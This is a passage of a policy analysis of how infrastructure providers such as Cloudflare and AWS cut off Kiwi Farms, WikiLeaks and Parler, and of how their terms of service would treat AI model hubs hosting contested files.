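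The usual objection is that providers will go on to use such discretion against other sites. Will Oremus of The Washington Post answered that Cloudflare's three terminated customers were at a point on the slippery slope that "offers ample traction". Reason, a libertarian magazine, doubted that Prince could keep the block from becoming a precedent just by asking people not to treat it as one. The EFF advised providers to concentrate on running reliable services if they cannot answer these questions consistently.

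In 2023 the EFF thought the precedent was being followed. Hurricane Electric, a backbone company that carries traffic between other networks, appeared to be partly denying service to one of its customers in order to disrupt Kiwi Farms, which was several steps further away. The EFF called such interference "usually a one-way ratchet", and suggested that a state attorney general might next press a backbone company to block a site that helps people get abortions. The case shows pressure reaching companies deeper in the network, which know even less about the content, but the target was still Kiwi Farms, so it does not show pressure spreading to other lawful sites.

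### What the disruption did to the forum

Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, who study online crime at the universities of Cambridge and Edinburgh, had been collecting the forum's public posts for years. Their data covers 10.1 million posts by about 59,200 accounts from January 2013 to the end of 2022. They added 525,000 messages from the forum's Telegram channels, 4.6 million posts from its main rival, Lolcow Farm, and 11,076 campaign tweets. They also used the analytics company Similarweb's estimates of visits to the forum's six main web addresses, which correlated fairly closely (0.83) with 19 million traffic records of their own.

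They measured the effect of the disruption from July to December 2022, with September 3 as the dividing line. By then many companies besides Cloudflare were involved:

| Date in 2022 | What happened | Effect on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| August 23 | A large DDoS attack | Posts fell about 35% and recovered the next day |
| August 27–28 | Internet providers discarded its traffic | Offline for two days |
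| September 3 | Cloudflare blocked it | Activity fell about 20% |
| September 5 | DDoS-Guard, a Russian protection company, dropped it | Activity fell much further |
| September 19–26 | All its addresses were unreachable | No activity |
| October 23–29 | Backbone companies, including Zayo, refused its traffic | No activity |
| December 22 | Internet providers discarded its traffic again | Activity fell about 70% |

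Cloudflare's block did fairly little by itself because the forum was still available at a Russian address. It also drew attention to the forum, with worldwide searches for Kiwi Farms rising sevenfold and visitor numbers briefly rising by about 85%. As with 8chan, the long outages came only after replacement suppliers and companies deeper in the network also refused to help.

Once the forum was stable again, posts, active users and visits were about half their earlier levels. Vu and colleagues compared the two periods using Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and would be 0 if neither period tended to be busier. For daily posts it was −0.89, which means that if one day were picked at random from each period, the later day would have fewer posts about 19 times out of 20. The outages alone cannot explain this drop, because the forum was completely offline for only about 15 of the 120 later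 days.

Many users moved to Telegram while the forum was down. At times in October and November, the forum and its Telegram channels together carried more messages than the forum had before the campaign. But most users returned when the forum came back online, and the Telegram channels gradually became quieter. There is little sign that people moved to the forum's rival, Lolcow Farm, where activity did not change significantly.

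Vu and colleagues also divided the members into a core group, the 9% of accounts that had written 80% of the posts, and casual users. About half of the core group posted again after September 3, but only 13% of the casual users did. They conclude that the disruption mainly drove away casual users. The figures don't support this very well, because the two groups together include all 57,589 accounts that had posted since 2013, and many of the casual users who "left" may have stopped years before the campaign. The halving of activity is much stronger evidence because it compares the months immediately before and after.

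Nearly 1,500 newcomers also joined. For the first two weeks, toxicity-scoring software rated their posts 2 to 2.5 times higher than before, well above existing members' posts. The newcomers' scores later fell to match everyone else's.

Vu and colleagues conclude that the campaign failed if its aim was to shut the forum down, and that halving the activity may be the best result anyone can expect. Sorrenti, however, wrote on September 5, before the long outages, that complete removal was "irrelevant" to whether the campaign had achieved its goals, according to BuzzFeed News. Neither judgment shows whether fewer people were harassed. Vu and colleagues had no police reports or other data on offline harm, and halving the number of posts could have halved the harassment or barely reduced it.

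The researchers also argue that the campaigners lost interest while the operator did not. Tweets peaked at nearly 900 on August 25 and had almost stopped within about a month. But counting tweets misses work done in private. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How hate sites evade the censor* reports that Liz Fong-Jones, a former Google engineer, contacted the researchers after reading the study and told them that she and a dozen colleagues had been working to take the forum down.

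Vu and colleagues expected court orders to work even less well. A company can act within hours, but a regulator that must assess each step and return to court might take months. Ofcom, Britain's regulator, has since partly confirmed this. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Ofcom's head of online safety acknowledges that having to go through the courts prevents "particularly speedy action" and asks the committee to consider a new power for urgent cases (Griffiths, 2026). Legal process in Britain therefore still has much the same weakness that Prince gave as his reason for the block.

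### How the forum stayed online

Moon first looked for other suppliers. DDoS-Guard and then DiamWall, another protection company, took the forum on and dropped it within days, although both said judging customers' content was not their job. But the hosting company VanwaTech and the registrar Epik, which had both helped 8chan, were keeping the forum online months later, according to The Daily Dot's *Epik, the far-right’s favorite hosting service, is now keeping Kiwi Farms alive*.

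Moon also reduced his dependence on suppliers. *Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025) uses Moon's public messages to trace how he bought his own servers and built his own protection against attacks. He still needed other companies to carry the forum's traffic. He said the backbone companies had stopped discarding it by January 2023, but the forum operated mainly on the dark web between May and July that year. When a Cloudflare failure disrupted much of the web on November 18, 2025, Kiwi Farms stayed online.

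Harica, a Greek company, changed its mind about cutting off Kiwi Farms because the forum had so few alternatives. Harica issues the certificates that let visitors confirm they have reached a genuine site on the dark web. In May 2023 it gave Kiwi Farms three days' notice that it would revoke the forum's certificates. Harica's staff received threats, but also a polite message pointing out that only one other company in the world issued such certificates. Harica postponed the decision the next day and waited for the police to investigate further.

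Yen does not conclude that providers should never act. Kiwi Farms lost visitors, and few site operators are as skilled and determined as Moon. But when a provider drops an operator like him, he may learn to run the site without it, and the provider then has no influence over him.

### Sites that distribute files

The study measured a community, so its results apply only partly to a model hub. Forum members need to be in the same place to talk, so every outage interrupts them. A weight file keeps working on the user's own machine after the site that supplied it has gone, so halving visits to a hub would slow the spread of its models without reducing the use of copies people already had. To measure the effect of a termination on a hub, researchers would have to count downloads, new uploads elsewhere and continued use, which Vu and colleagues had no reason to do.

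A large hub would be much harder to rebuild than a forum. Moon moved about seven terabytes of content when he rebuilt his site in October 2022. Hugging Face stored 20 petabytes in 2025, nearly 3,000 times as much. The study may therefore underestimate the effect of termination on a hub. It may also overestimate the effect on any single model, because a LoRA of a few hundred megabytes is easy to post somewhere else.

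Vu and colleagues attribute much of the forum's survival to its operator, Moon, who worked persistently to keep it online and could not easily be arrested for what his users did. A company that runs a model hub might give in sooner, or change its rules to keep its suppliers. Vu and colleagues also note that earlier research on takedowns looked at single websites with plainly illegal content, such as malware, and they expect an active community to be harder to remove. A site that only stores files might therefore be easier to take down than Kiwi Farms, but the earlier research is not a close match either, because many models are lawful.

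Some communities do both. *It Takes a Forum* (Butler, 2026) examined 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 Reddit posts about fake intimate images, all from June to November 2025. Users on 4chan shared 156 LoRAs made to depict 141 female celebrities, and experienced users on both sites taught newcomers. The finding that Kiwi Farms' users followed it to Telegram and back is more relevant to groups like these. If a storage company deletes a LoRA, members who kept a copy can upload it again and tell the others where to find it.

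## Amazon Web Services removes WikiLeaks (2010) and Parler (2021)

AWS stores its customers' files on its own machines, so a site goes offline as soon as AWS withdraws service, even if nobody attacks it. AWS says it does not discriminate by political viewpoint, but it has never made a general promise of neutrality like Cloudflare's. Its customers also accept rules about content when they sign up, so AWS could cite a contract and did not have to explain a departure from its own policy, as Prince did.

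### WikiLeaks, December 2010

According to the internet-monitoring company Netcraft, WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, had used Amazon's servers since it released the Iraq War Logs in October 2010. On November 28, it began publishing from a collection of 250,000 American diplomatic cables. The Associated Press (2010) reported that attackers flooded its Swedish host, Bahnhof, with traffic that day, and WikiLeaks turned to Amazon.

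On Tuesday, November 30, 2010, staff of the Senate's homeland security committee contacted Amazon and asked, among other things, "Are there plans to take the site down?", according to CT Mirror (2010). Amazon called back the next morning to say it had stopped hosting WikiLeaks. The site was unavailable for hours, then came back on servers in Sweden and France. The committee's chairman, Joe Lieberman, called on every other company hosting WikiLeaks to drop it immediately (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Amazon Severs Ties With Wikileaks*).

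Amazon denied that a government inquiry or the attacks had prompted the removal. Its statement, which Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010) reprinted, cited terms that required customers to "own or otherwise control all of the rights" to their content and barred content that would "cause injury to any person or entity". Amazon argued that WikiLeaks had no rights in the cables and could not have carefully redacted 250,000 documents to protect the people in them. Human rights organisations had asked WikiLeaks not to name activists who might face persecution.

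The argument about rights is weak. Boing Boing pointed out that works of the US government carry no copyright, and that many books Amazon sold would fail the same test. The argument about injury is better, because it concerns harm to identifiable people and a publisher's ability to prevent it. Neither argument explains the timing. WikiLeaks was already an Amazon customer when it published the war logs, and Amazon acted only after Senate staff called. The call may not have been the cause, since the cables were also getting heavy press coverage. Still, Amazon's explanation would be more convincing if it had acted in October.

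Reitman and Hofmann, writing for the EFF, accepted that Amazon had a right to choose what it hosted. They objected that the government could not have ordered the removal, because the First Amendment forbids it to censor speech in advance, yet a senator's staff had apparently got the same result with a phone call. They expected other companies to receive similar calls. WikiLeaks said that if Amazon disliked the First Amendment it should "get out of the business of selling books", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon boots WikiLeaks from its computers* (2010).

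In *Amazon's Wikileaks Takedown* (2010), Hal Roberts thought that Amazon's denial, if true, made things worse, because a senator at least answers to voters, whereas Amazon had settled hard questions about rights and harm by interpreting its own terms. He had studied DDoS attacks on independent media and estimated that only a couple of dozen organisations could withstand the largest attacks. He did not think WikiLeaks had a right to Amazon's service, but he wanted such companies to follow a published procedure before removing political material.

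### Seven weeks of warnings to Parler

Ten years later AWS did have a procedure. Parler was a social network popular with supporters of President Donald Trump, and AWS had hosted it since June 2018. By January 2021 it had about 15 million accounts, by its own count, and was paying AWS more than $300,000 a month, according to BuzzFeed News. Parler generally reviewed posts only after someone complained, and used a "jury" system to decide what to remove.

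Amazon Web Services (AWS) began warning Parler on November 17, 2020, according to *Opposition to Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2021), its brief in the later lawsuit. It sent Parler two posts that threatened violence and asked whether they broke Parler's rules and how Parler dealt with such content. Two days later Parler answered that it had referred one of them for investigation. Over the next seven weeks AWS sent more than 100 further examples, in which users called for hanging named officials, shooting police officers and killing Black and Jewish people. One user told readers to form militias and "acquire targets" for January 20, Inauguration Day.

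Parler (2021) described the same weeks differently. It said it had investigated the posts and removed those that encouraged violence. It also said AWS had never called Parler's system inadequate. AWS flagged nothing between December 19 and January 8, and on January 6 it told Parler to consider one complaint "resolved". AWS replied that Parler had often removed posts late, or only after several requests.

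Supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Two days later Twitter banned Trump, and so many people rushed to Parler that it went down for seven hours. It came back with a backlog of 26,000 posts that might encourage violence. In calls with AWS on January 8 and 9, Parler proposed relying mainly on volunteers to deal with such posts.

AWS sent its suspension notice on January 9. It wrote that violent content was increasing, that Parler removed some of it but "not always with urgency", that much of what AWS had reported was still online, and that it did not believe volunteers could keep up. It also quoted Parler's chief executive, John Matze, saying he did not "feel responsible for any of this". The suspension would begin at 11:59 p.m. Pacific Time the next day, giving Parler little more than a day to find another host. AWS promised to preserve Parler's data and help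 it move. Apple and Google removed Parler's app from their stores in the same few days.

### Why the court refused to restore service

Parler sued on January 11 and asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington to make AWS restore service while the case continued. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused ten days later. She found in her *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) that Parler was unlikely to win on any of its three claims.

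Parler's contract claim was the most relevant to other AWS customers. Parler relied on a clause that let either side end the agreement if the other committed a serious breach and did not fix it within 30 days. Rothstein pointed to the next clause, which let AWS terminate immediately upon notice whenever it had the right to suspend. AWS had that right whenever the customer was in breach, and Parler did not deny that some posts broke AWS's rules, so the 30-day period did not protect it.

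Parler also claimed that AWS had conspired with Twitter to eliminate a competitor. Rothstein called the evidence "dwindlingly slight". AWS did not yet host Twitter's feed, so it could not have removed similar posts there. The last claim, that AWS had wrongfully interfered with Parler's business, failed largely because AWS appeared to be using its rights under the contract.

Parler said the shutdown threatened it with "extinction", but conceded that money could compensate for much of the harm. It also said it was improving its moderation and planned to screen posts with AI. Rothstein answered that restoring service before the new system was ready would bring the violent posts back, and that the public interest did not favour forcing AWS to host them. Free-speech rights played no part, because the First Amendment binds only the government.

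AWS had a further defence in Section 230, an American law that protects online services when they restrict objectionable material in good faith. Parler objected that AWS had removed the whole network, including millions of accounts that had broken no rules. Rothstein decided the motion without ruling on the point. A model hub could make the same objection if it lost its storage over a few files.

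The judge also did not decide whether Parler's moderation was good enough. The contract required Parler to ensure that its users followed AWS's rules, so on her reading a single post that broke those rules could have put Parler in breach. AWS gave Parler more of a chance than the contract required by working with it for weeks, and the ruling does not oblige AWS to do the same for another customer.

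The order was preliminary and did not dismiss Parler's claims. Parler dropped the federal case on March 2, 2021, and sued in a Washington state court for defamation and breach of contract, according to The Hill's *Parler drops federal lawsuit against Amazon, files in state court*. It argued there that a hosted site needs 30 days' notice, as Engadget's *Parler sues Amazon again, this time in Washington state* reported. AWS called the suit meritless. The case moved between courts for months before Rothstein sent it back to the county court, according to The Chronicle.

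### Five weeks offline

On the evening of the notice, Matze gave users two estimates of Parler's downtime, less than 12 hours and up to a week. A limited page appeared on January 18, according to Snopes' *Is Parler Being Supported by a Russian Company?*. Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* that the page depended on a Russian-owned service. The network itself returned on February 15, five weeks after AWS cut it off.

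By then Parler had found a new host, SkySilk, a small Los Angeles company. Its chief executive said SkySilk did not condone hate but defended "the right to private judgment", according to *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk* (Turton, 2021). MediaPost's *Social Platform Parler Returns Online* reported that Parler had replaced Matze with an interim chief executive and said it no longer relied on "Big Tech". Users' old posts seemed to be missing, according to CNN's *Parler comes back online 1 month after going dark*, and Data Center Dynamics noted that the app stores still excluded Parler.

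Matze had said that Parler avoided Amazon's proprietary tools so that it could leave quickly, but this helped less than he expected. Parler told the court that the publicity had driven away current and potential business partners, so its main difficulty was probably finding a company willing to host it. WikiLeaks was back online within hours because its old host agreed to take it back.

### Judging the moderation process

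In its suspension notice, AWS objected that Parler was "unable to effectively identify and remove content that encourages or incites violence", not simply that it had violent posts, which any large network has. According to Parler, AWS had told it in December that other customers had similar problems, and that AWS expected more abuse reports about Twitter once it carried Twitter's feed.

AWS was therefore testing for adequate moderation, meaning a process that actually finds and removes prohibited content. It described the test more generally in its *Response to Congress Letter re Parler Suspension* (2021). When AWS receives a complaint, it notifies the customer and considers the nature of the content, the customer's record, and the customer's "ability and willingness" to find and remove such material. Most cases end when the customer removes the content. In 2020 AWS acted against content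 or resources linked to about 75 accounts, not counting spam, malware and phishing. It said it had not terminated any customer over content since 2017, because it prefers to suspend the services that make the content public. It also described the Parler decision as a suspension, though for Parler's users the effect was the same as a termination.

AWS's test is broader than the one Prince applied to 8chan, which required a deliberate refusal to moderate and a link to killings. A customer that tries to moderate but falls behind can fail AWS's test, and AWS needed only what it called a "serious risk" of further violence. But a customer can pass by improving its moderation process, and AWS does not have to judge every post.

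It can be unclear whose rules the process has to enforce. AWS wrote that it respected Parler's right to decide what to allow, but it measured Parler's moderation against AWS's own terms. The difference hardly mattered for calls for murder, because Parler said that it removed those too. It would matter a great deal if a hub's rules allowed a lawful model that AWS wanted removed. More moderators would not help, because AWS would be objecting to the hub's rules and not to how well the hub enforced them.

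### The complaints about timing

Parler's case that the decision was arbitrary relies mainly on how suddenly AWS changed its mind. AWS had known about the jury system since 2018 and was still trying to sell Parler more services in December. Parler also noted that Amazon employees had publicly demanded a ban on the day of the notice. AWS can answer that the riot, the surge of new users and the approaching inauguration had made slow moderation much more dangerous within three days.

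That answer justifies acting quickly, but a customer could not tell from it what would have been enough. AWS never gave Parler a maximum backlog or removal time. By Parler's own count, it removed all but about 1,000 of the 26,000 posts within 48 hours, or roughly 520 an hour, before the shutdown. If that count is right, its moderators did better than AWS had predicted, although it reveals little about posts that nobody had reported.

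Outsiders cannot easily check AWS's judgment either. When members of Congress asked who had made the final decision, AWS replied only that it followed the review process. All the reviewers are AWS employees, and customers have no independent appeal.

Other critics thought AWS had waited too long. BuzzFeed News reported that some employees had filed internal complaints about hate speech on Parler and that thousands of people had signed a petition for a ban. AWS's evidence partly supports these critics, because it had been reporting violent posts to Parler since November, and Parler's method of moderation had changed little before the removal. Lieberman had also complained in 2010 that AWS took too long to remove WikiLeaks.

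It is much less clear that an earlier suspension would have prevented any violence. AWS cited reports that rioters had used sites including Parler to share routes around the police and lists of tools for forcing doors. Parler replied that none of the people whose arrests the media had reported by January 11 had an account. Five days of arrests are a small sample, but even if rioters did use Parler to plan, they could have used another site instead. A written deadline in November would have been better than the sudden decision in January, because Parler would have known what to fix and AWS would have had a reason to act before the riot if Parler didn't fix it.

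### What the test would ask of a model hub

A hub would need a reporting channel that outsiders can use, including people who find a model of themselves and have no account on the site. It would also need enough staff to answer the reports, since AWS compared Parler's backlog with the number of people available to clear it.

AWS's contract required Parler to "immediately suspend access" to prohibited content it learned of. Speed matters even more for models, because users keep the copies they download. If people download a harmful LoRA 100 times a day, removing it after one day leaves 100 copies in circulation, while removal after 30 days leaves 3,000.

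Finding prohibited models that nobody has reported would be harder than finding violent posts. A moderator can read a post in seconds, but a hub has to judge a model by its name, description and sample images, or by running it. An uploader could easily get past volunteers by choosing a vague name and leaving out the samples.

AWS's notice to Parler did not discuss repeat offenders, but a hub could hardly pass the test without a policy on repeat uploaders. If it deletes a file but leaves the account open, the uploader can post a slightly altered copy. Civitai's 17,500 bans in 2024 are some evidence of a working process. AWS would also want to know how long removals took and how many complaints were still unresolved.

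A hub that failed the test could lose far more than the models at issue. AWS says it disables only the specific resource that holds prohibited content. But because Hugging Face stores files in shared blocks, the smallest resource AWS could identify without the hub's help might be the entire store. A promise to preserve the data, like the one AWS made to Parler, would then matter more to the hub than a few extra days' notice, because the hub could keep copying its files after the site went offline.

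## What the providers' terms say about model files

Parler's lawsuit failed largely because its contract let AWS act as soon as users broke the rules. A model hub accepts similar contracts from every company it rents from. In late 2026 those contracts have many rules about child abuse, malware and spam, but almost nothing about distributing AI models. Among the policies of Cloudflare, AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and the web-hosting company Vercel, only Microsoft's mentions model weights, and it does so to stop customers from copying the models inside Microsoft's own services. A provider that wanted to remove a hub's file would have to rely on general words such as "harmful" or "rights".

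### The rules in force

Most of the documents are recent. Cloudflare last updated its *Service-Specific Terms* (2026) on June 9. Microsoft reworded its acceptable-use policy, which covers its Azure cloud, on June 15. Google Cloud last changed its policy on June 23, when it added the rules for its mapping service. AWS (2021) has kept the same six prohibitions since July 1, 2021. That was more than a year before the release of Stable Diffusion, the image model that many of Civitai's LoRAs build on. Vercel's *Acceptable Use Policy* is the most detailed of the five about sexual content.

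| Provider | Illegal content and harm | Sexual content | Malware | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare (storage) | Anything it judges illegal or harmful | Child sexual exploitation | Viruses and other malicious code | Separate terms for models it runs |
| AWS | Illegal activity, violating rights, encouraging violence or other serious harm | Child sexual exploitation | Attacks on the security of computers and networks | Separate policy for its AI services |
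| Google Cloud | Illegal activity, violating rights, promoting violence | Child sexual exploitation, non-consensual explicit imagery | Viruses and other destructive or deceptive items | The same rules cover AI agents |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Anything the law prohibits, violating rights | No specific clause | Distributing malware | No extracting weights from its services; separate code for its AI services |
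| Vercel | Unlawful purposes, violating rights, enabling serious harm | Non-consensual intimate imagery, including deepfakes; obscene or sexually exploitative content | Undermining the security of computer systems | Extra limits on its AI services |

As written, Microsoft's general policy is the closest to content neutrality, because it mostly limits content that is illegal or violates other people's rights. Cloudflare has argued for neutrality more than the other providers have, but its storage terms let it remove whatever it considers harmful in its "sole judgment". Its promise of neutrality mainly covers services that don't store anything permanently.

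The rules that providers have added about AI mostly cover the AI they sell. Microsoft's policy forbids customers to "exfiltrate" (copy out) "the weights of any AI models" in its services. Microsoft said it reworded the policy in June for clarity, but SAMexpert, a software-licensing consultancy, reported that the ban now applies across all of Microsoft's online services.

Google's changes follow a similar pattern. In February 2023 it updated its prohibitions on promoting terrorism and child sexual exploitation. The July 1 version (Google Cloud, 2025) already banned non-consensual explicit imagery. By February 2026, Google had also banned customers from probing its services for weaknesses or evading their filters (Google Cloud, 2026). The current policy adds a paragraph on AI agents, which are programs that take actions for a user. Google's clause on weapons applies only to customers of its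 mapping service. None of these terms addresses customers who use Google's machines to give away a model.

Smaller and more specialised companies have rules that could affect a hub just as much. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of Akamai, one of Cloudflare's main CDN rivals, bars non-consensual explicit imagery. Akamai's previous policy, from 2019, applied until August 1, 2026. Backblaze, one of the cheaper storage companies a small hub might choose, promises reasonable notice and a chance to fix a violation "where practicable". But it can suspend an account without warning if the violation involves CSAM, non-consensual intimate imagery, other illegal activity or a legal risk to Backblaze itself.

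### Cloudflare's three categories

Cloudflare divides its products into hosting, security and what it calls core internet technology, and applies a different rule to each.

Hosting products store the permanent copy of a customer's content. Cloudflare may remove content from them that exploits children, infringes intellectual property, spreads active malware, helps with illegal drug sales or human trafficking, or is "otherwise illegal, harmful, or violates the rights of others". It removes defamatory content only after a legal process has found it defamatory, but it can decide for itself what is harmful. According to Cloudflare's *Our approach to abuse*, the company generally notifies the site's operator when it removes something and may restore it after hearing the operator's response.

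**Security** products relay and protect content that another company hosts. For these, Cloudflare follows its 2022 policy of deferring to American law and court orders. It also withdraws them from customers under sanctions. When it blocks a page under a court order, it tries to link to the order so that visitors can see who demanded the block. It normally forwards other complaints to the site's operator and host, and gives the host the IP address of the server that holds the content. In some cases, the person complaining can ask Cloudflare not to send the complaint to the operator.

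**Core internet technology** includes DNS and WARP, an app that carries a user's traffic through Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare generally challenges or appeals orders to block content through these products. Prince and Starzak explain that Cloudflare can't easily limit such a block to one country, so the strictest country's law would apply to everyone. Most of the orders they describe came from disputes with copyright holders.

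R2 is a hosting product. Cloudflare's terms place it in the "Developer Platform", along with tools for running websites and small programs, and say that this platform, unlike most Cloudflare products, "can be used to host content". Cloudflare's general abuse page doesn't list R2 among its hosting products, so someone complaining about a model stored on R2 would have to read the terms to find out which rule applies.

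The reason for treating R2 more strictly is that deleting a file from it can take the file offline. If Cloudflare only caches a LoRA, it fetches the file again from the hub's own storage at the next download request. If the hub keeps its only copy in R2, deletion takes the LoRA offline until someone uploads it again. In *Out of the Clouds and into the weeds*, a 2019 post about Cloudflare's newer products, Paine described Cloudflare in this position as the "definitive repository" for the content. Cloudflare then has no other host to forward a complaint to, and it can remove one file without affecting the rest of the site. American copyright law and the EU's Digital Services Act also distinguish storing content from caching it.

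Paine applied the same reasoning to IPFS, a network with no host, in which many computers share copies of a file and any of them can supply it. Cloudflare offered a gateway to IPFS but could not remove anything from the network, so it planned to clear its own temporary copies only when an American court ordered it to. Some IPFS users wanted gateways to block files on a shared list of hashes, while others thought people would abuse such a list. If a hub moved its models to such a network, Cloudflare would have very little to switch off.

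His argument that Cloudflare can't act precisely is weaker. He wrote that Cloudflare can't withdraw its security and CDN services from "only a sliver" of a website, so it would have to drop a whole domain or subdomain, and everyone who had uploaded to the site would lose protection because of one user's file. But in the same post he described how Cloudflare puts warning pages in front of phishing pages, usually at the level of a single web address. It could technically do the same to the page for one model. It chooses not to because it thinks, reasonably, that a company that only relays content should not judge it.

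Under the Developer Platform terms, a customer who stores harmful content may lose "Cloudflare Services", not just R2. If Civitai kept a file in R2 that Cloudflare found harmful, the contract would apparently let Cloudflare end the site's CDN service and DDoS protection as well. That would conflict with Cloudflare's 2022 policy of ending security services only for narrow legal reasons, but Cloudflare could change that policy.

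A hub in this position might also have trouble getting its files back. Cloudflare says customers "may be permitted" to access their stored content for up to 30 days after their service ends, but this access is subject to Cloudflare's right to block harmful content, and Cloudflare has no duty to keep anything. Thirty days would be ample even for a hub as large as Hugging Face, but if Cloudflare refused access, a hub could lose even the files that nobody had complained about.

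### Providers that also run models

Cloudflare started to become a distributor of models itself on November 17, 2025, when it announced that Replicate was joining the company (Cloudflare, 2025). Replicate runs models for developers, who send requests and receive the output over the internet. Its catalogue had more than 50,000 open-source and fine-tuned models, and it also sold access to closed models such as GPT-5. Cloudflare planned to add the whole catalogue to Workers AI, its own service for running models, and to let customers bring their own models. It has continued to expand since then, and in *One year later* (2026) it promised "more local open-source models" to governments that worry about depending on foreign AI.

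In its terms, Cloudflare calls the models in this catalogue "Third-Party Products" that it does not control and accepts no liability for. Users must follow the usage rules of whoever licensed the model, and Cloudflare can suspend users immediately if it suspects a breach. So if a developer forbids sexual images, for example, Cloudflare can enforce that rule without taking its own position on them. It can also act when a customer uses the service to create illegal or harmful content, a stricter condition than the one for R2, which mentions only storing such content.

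It is still hard to call this content neutral. Paine wrote that Cloudflare asks whether each new product does anything people could see as "organizing, analyzing, or promoting content". Replicate's catalogue organises and promotes models. Cloudflare described Replicate as a hub where developers discover and share models, publish their own versions and collect stars from other users. In 2019, Cloudflare distinguished infrastructure from services that select content. Under that distinction, it should moderate this catalogue much as Hugging Face moderates its site.

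Cloudflare can choose the models in its own catalogue and still stay neutral about the lawful files its R2 customers upload, just as it already applies different rules to storage and to DDoS protection. But the catalogue makes cutting off a model hub harder to defend. A hub that lost its storage could point out that Cloudflare now competes with it for the same developers. Parler's similar claim about Twitter failed for lack of evidence, but Twitter was only another AWS customer, whereas Cloudflare owns Replicate. If Cloudflare's catalogue included similar models, the hub could also ask why those were acceptable.

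The purchase also weakens a storage company's usual excuse that it can't tell what a model does from its weight file. Cloudflare now has the staff and machines to run the model and find out. Testing every file in R2 would be a bad idea, and the terms seem to rule it out, because Cloudflare promises to use customers' content only as needed to provide the service. Testing a single model after a detailed complaint would be much easier to justify.

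AWS also treats storing models differently from running them. Its *Responsible AI Policy* (AWS, 2025) sets extra rules for the AI services AWS provides, including models from other companies. Customers may not use them to depict a person's likeness without consent, make non-consensual sexual images or deliberately get around safety filters. The general policy, which governs files in S3, has none of these clauses. A customer who runs a downloaded model on an ordinary server rented from AWS is probably bound only by the general policy, because AWS isn't providing the model.

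The gap is wider at Microsoft. The April 2025 version of its code of conduct for AI services bans all sexually explicit content, even when lawful and fictional, while its general policy doesn't mention sex. According to SAMexpert, the Azure terms have expressly applied this code to other companies' models in Foundry, Microsoft's model catalogue, since July 2026. An artist could therefore keep a model for erotic drawings in Azure storage but could not use Microsoft's AI services to make the drawings.

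Being stricter about running a model than about storing it is reasonable. The company that runs the model receives the user's request, generates the image and sends it back, so it is much closer to any harm than a company that stores a file. AWS and Microsoft also have less to justify than Cloudflare, because neither has made a general promise of neutrality.

### Three files and the hub that holds them

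Imagine a hub with a million lawful files and three others:

- a chat model under an open licence, which someone has altered so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests
- a LoRA that draws a named actress, made without her permission
- an image model that someone has tuned to produce CSAM

The table gives the most natural reading of each company's general or storage terms. Vercel would more likely run the hub's web pages than store its weights, but Vercel's rules cover both.

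| Provider | Chat model without refusals | LoRA of the actress | Model tuned for CSAM | The whole hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Allowed unless Cloudflare judges it harmful | Depends on her rights and Cloudflare's judgment | Barred | May lose service, but policy favours narrow action |
| AWS | Probably allowed | Depends on her rights | Barred | Depends partly on its moderation |
| Google Cloud | Probably allowed | Barred if it is for explicit images | Barred | May lose the services it used |
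| Microsoft | Probably allowed | Depends on her rights | Barred where illegal | Suspension only as far as necessary |
| Vercel | Unclear | Barred if it is for deepfake nudes | Barred | May lose service immediately |

**The chat model.** Developers train chat models to decline requests such as instructions for making a weapon, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. No company in the table has a rule about distributing the retrained model. AWS forbids customers to "promote, or actively encourage" violence or other serious harm, but a weight file doesn't encourage anyone to do anything. AWS and Microsoft also forbid customers to get around safety measures, but only in their own AI services. Vercel's ban on enabling serious harm is broader and might well cover a model that explains how to make a weapon. Read that way, though, it might also cover a chemistry textbook, which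 Vercel presumably doesn't want to ban.

A provider could also object to the model on licensing grounds. Cloudflare makes customers responsible for following the licences of other people's software in their content, and AWS has a similar clause for software that customers run. Some open licences for AI models forbid particular uses, and a breach would give the provider a reason to act without deciding whether the model was dangerous. If the licence allows any change and any use, only Cloudflare's open-ended right to remove "harmful" content clearly covers the file.

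The LoRA might draw the actress in a raincoat or nude, depending on the user's instructions. The providers' rules about sexual images mostly cover the images, not the tools for making them. Google's wording comes closest to covering the tool, because it bans using the service for an "unlawful, invasive" purpose and gives non-consensual explicit imagery as an example. A LoRA whose page advertises nude pictures of the actress seems to have that purpose. If the page shows only a portrait in ordinary clothes, Google would have to guess how people intend to use the LoRA.

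Vercel's rule on deepfakes forbids sharing the imagery or threatening to share it. Any nude sample pictures on the LoRA's page would break that rule, but the hub could comply by deleting them and keeping the file. Vercel might then invoke its ban on enabling "sexually exploitative" conduct. Cloudflare, AWS and Microsoft would have to decide whether the LoRA violates the actress's rights, which depends on whether the law where she lives protects a person's likeness. The decision would be easier for AWS if the hub used AWS's AI services to run the LoRA, because AWS's separate AI policy requires her consent for any depiction, clothed or not.

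Every provider has grounds to remove the model tuned for CSAM, though some providers' terms cover it more clearly than others. Cloudflare's hosting policy covers content that "encourages the creation of" CSAM, and its current terms cover content that facilitates child sexual exploitation. Both phrases fit the model even if the file contains no image. Backblaze bars content that "constitutes CSAM", which arguably leaves out a file of numbers, but it also bars content that promotes the sexual exploitation of minors. Microsoft's general policy depends on the law, and countries differ on whether the file itself is illegal. Microsoft's AI code bans such content "whether or not prohibited by law", but it applies only to the company's AI services.

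Cloudflare would also have a harder decision if it only cached this model, because its rule for security services depends on American law. If the images are illegal under that law but the file that can produce them is not, the rule would not clearly cover it. Cloudflare would probably find a way to act anyway, since hardly anyone would object.

**The hub.** All five companies hold a customer responsible for what its users do, or can suspend the customer because of it, so the hub can't defend itself by saying that a stranger uploaded the files. The companies differ in how much of the service they expect to take away. Prince and Starzak gave an example close to the hub's situation. If a shopping platform with millions of customers uses one of Cloudflare's storage products and a single customer breaks the rules, Cloudflare "will not automatically terminate" that product for the whole platform.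 That wording still allows Cloudflare to terminate it, but the company would presumably ask the hub to delete the CSAM model and keep serving the rest.

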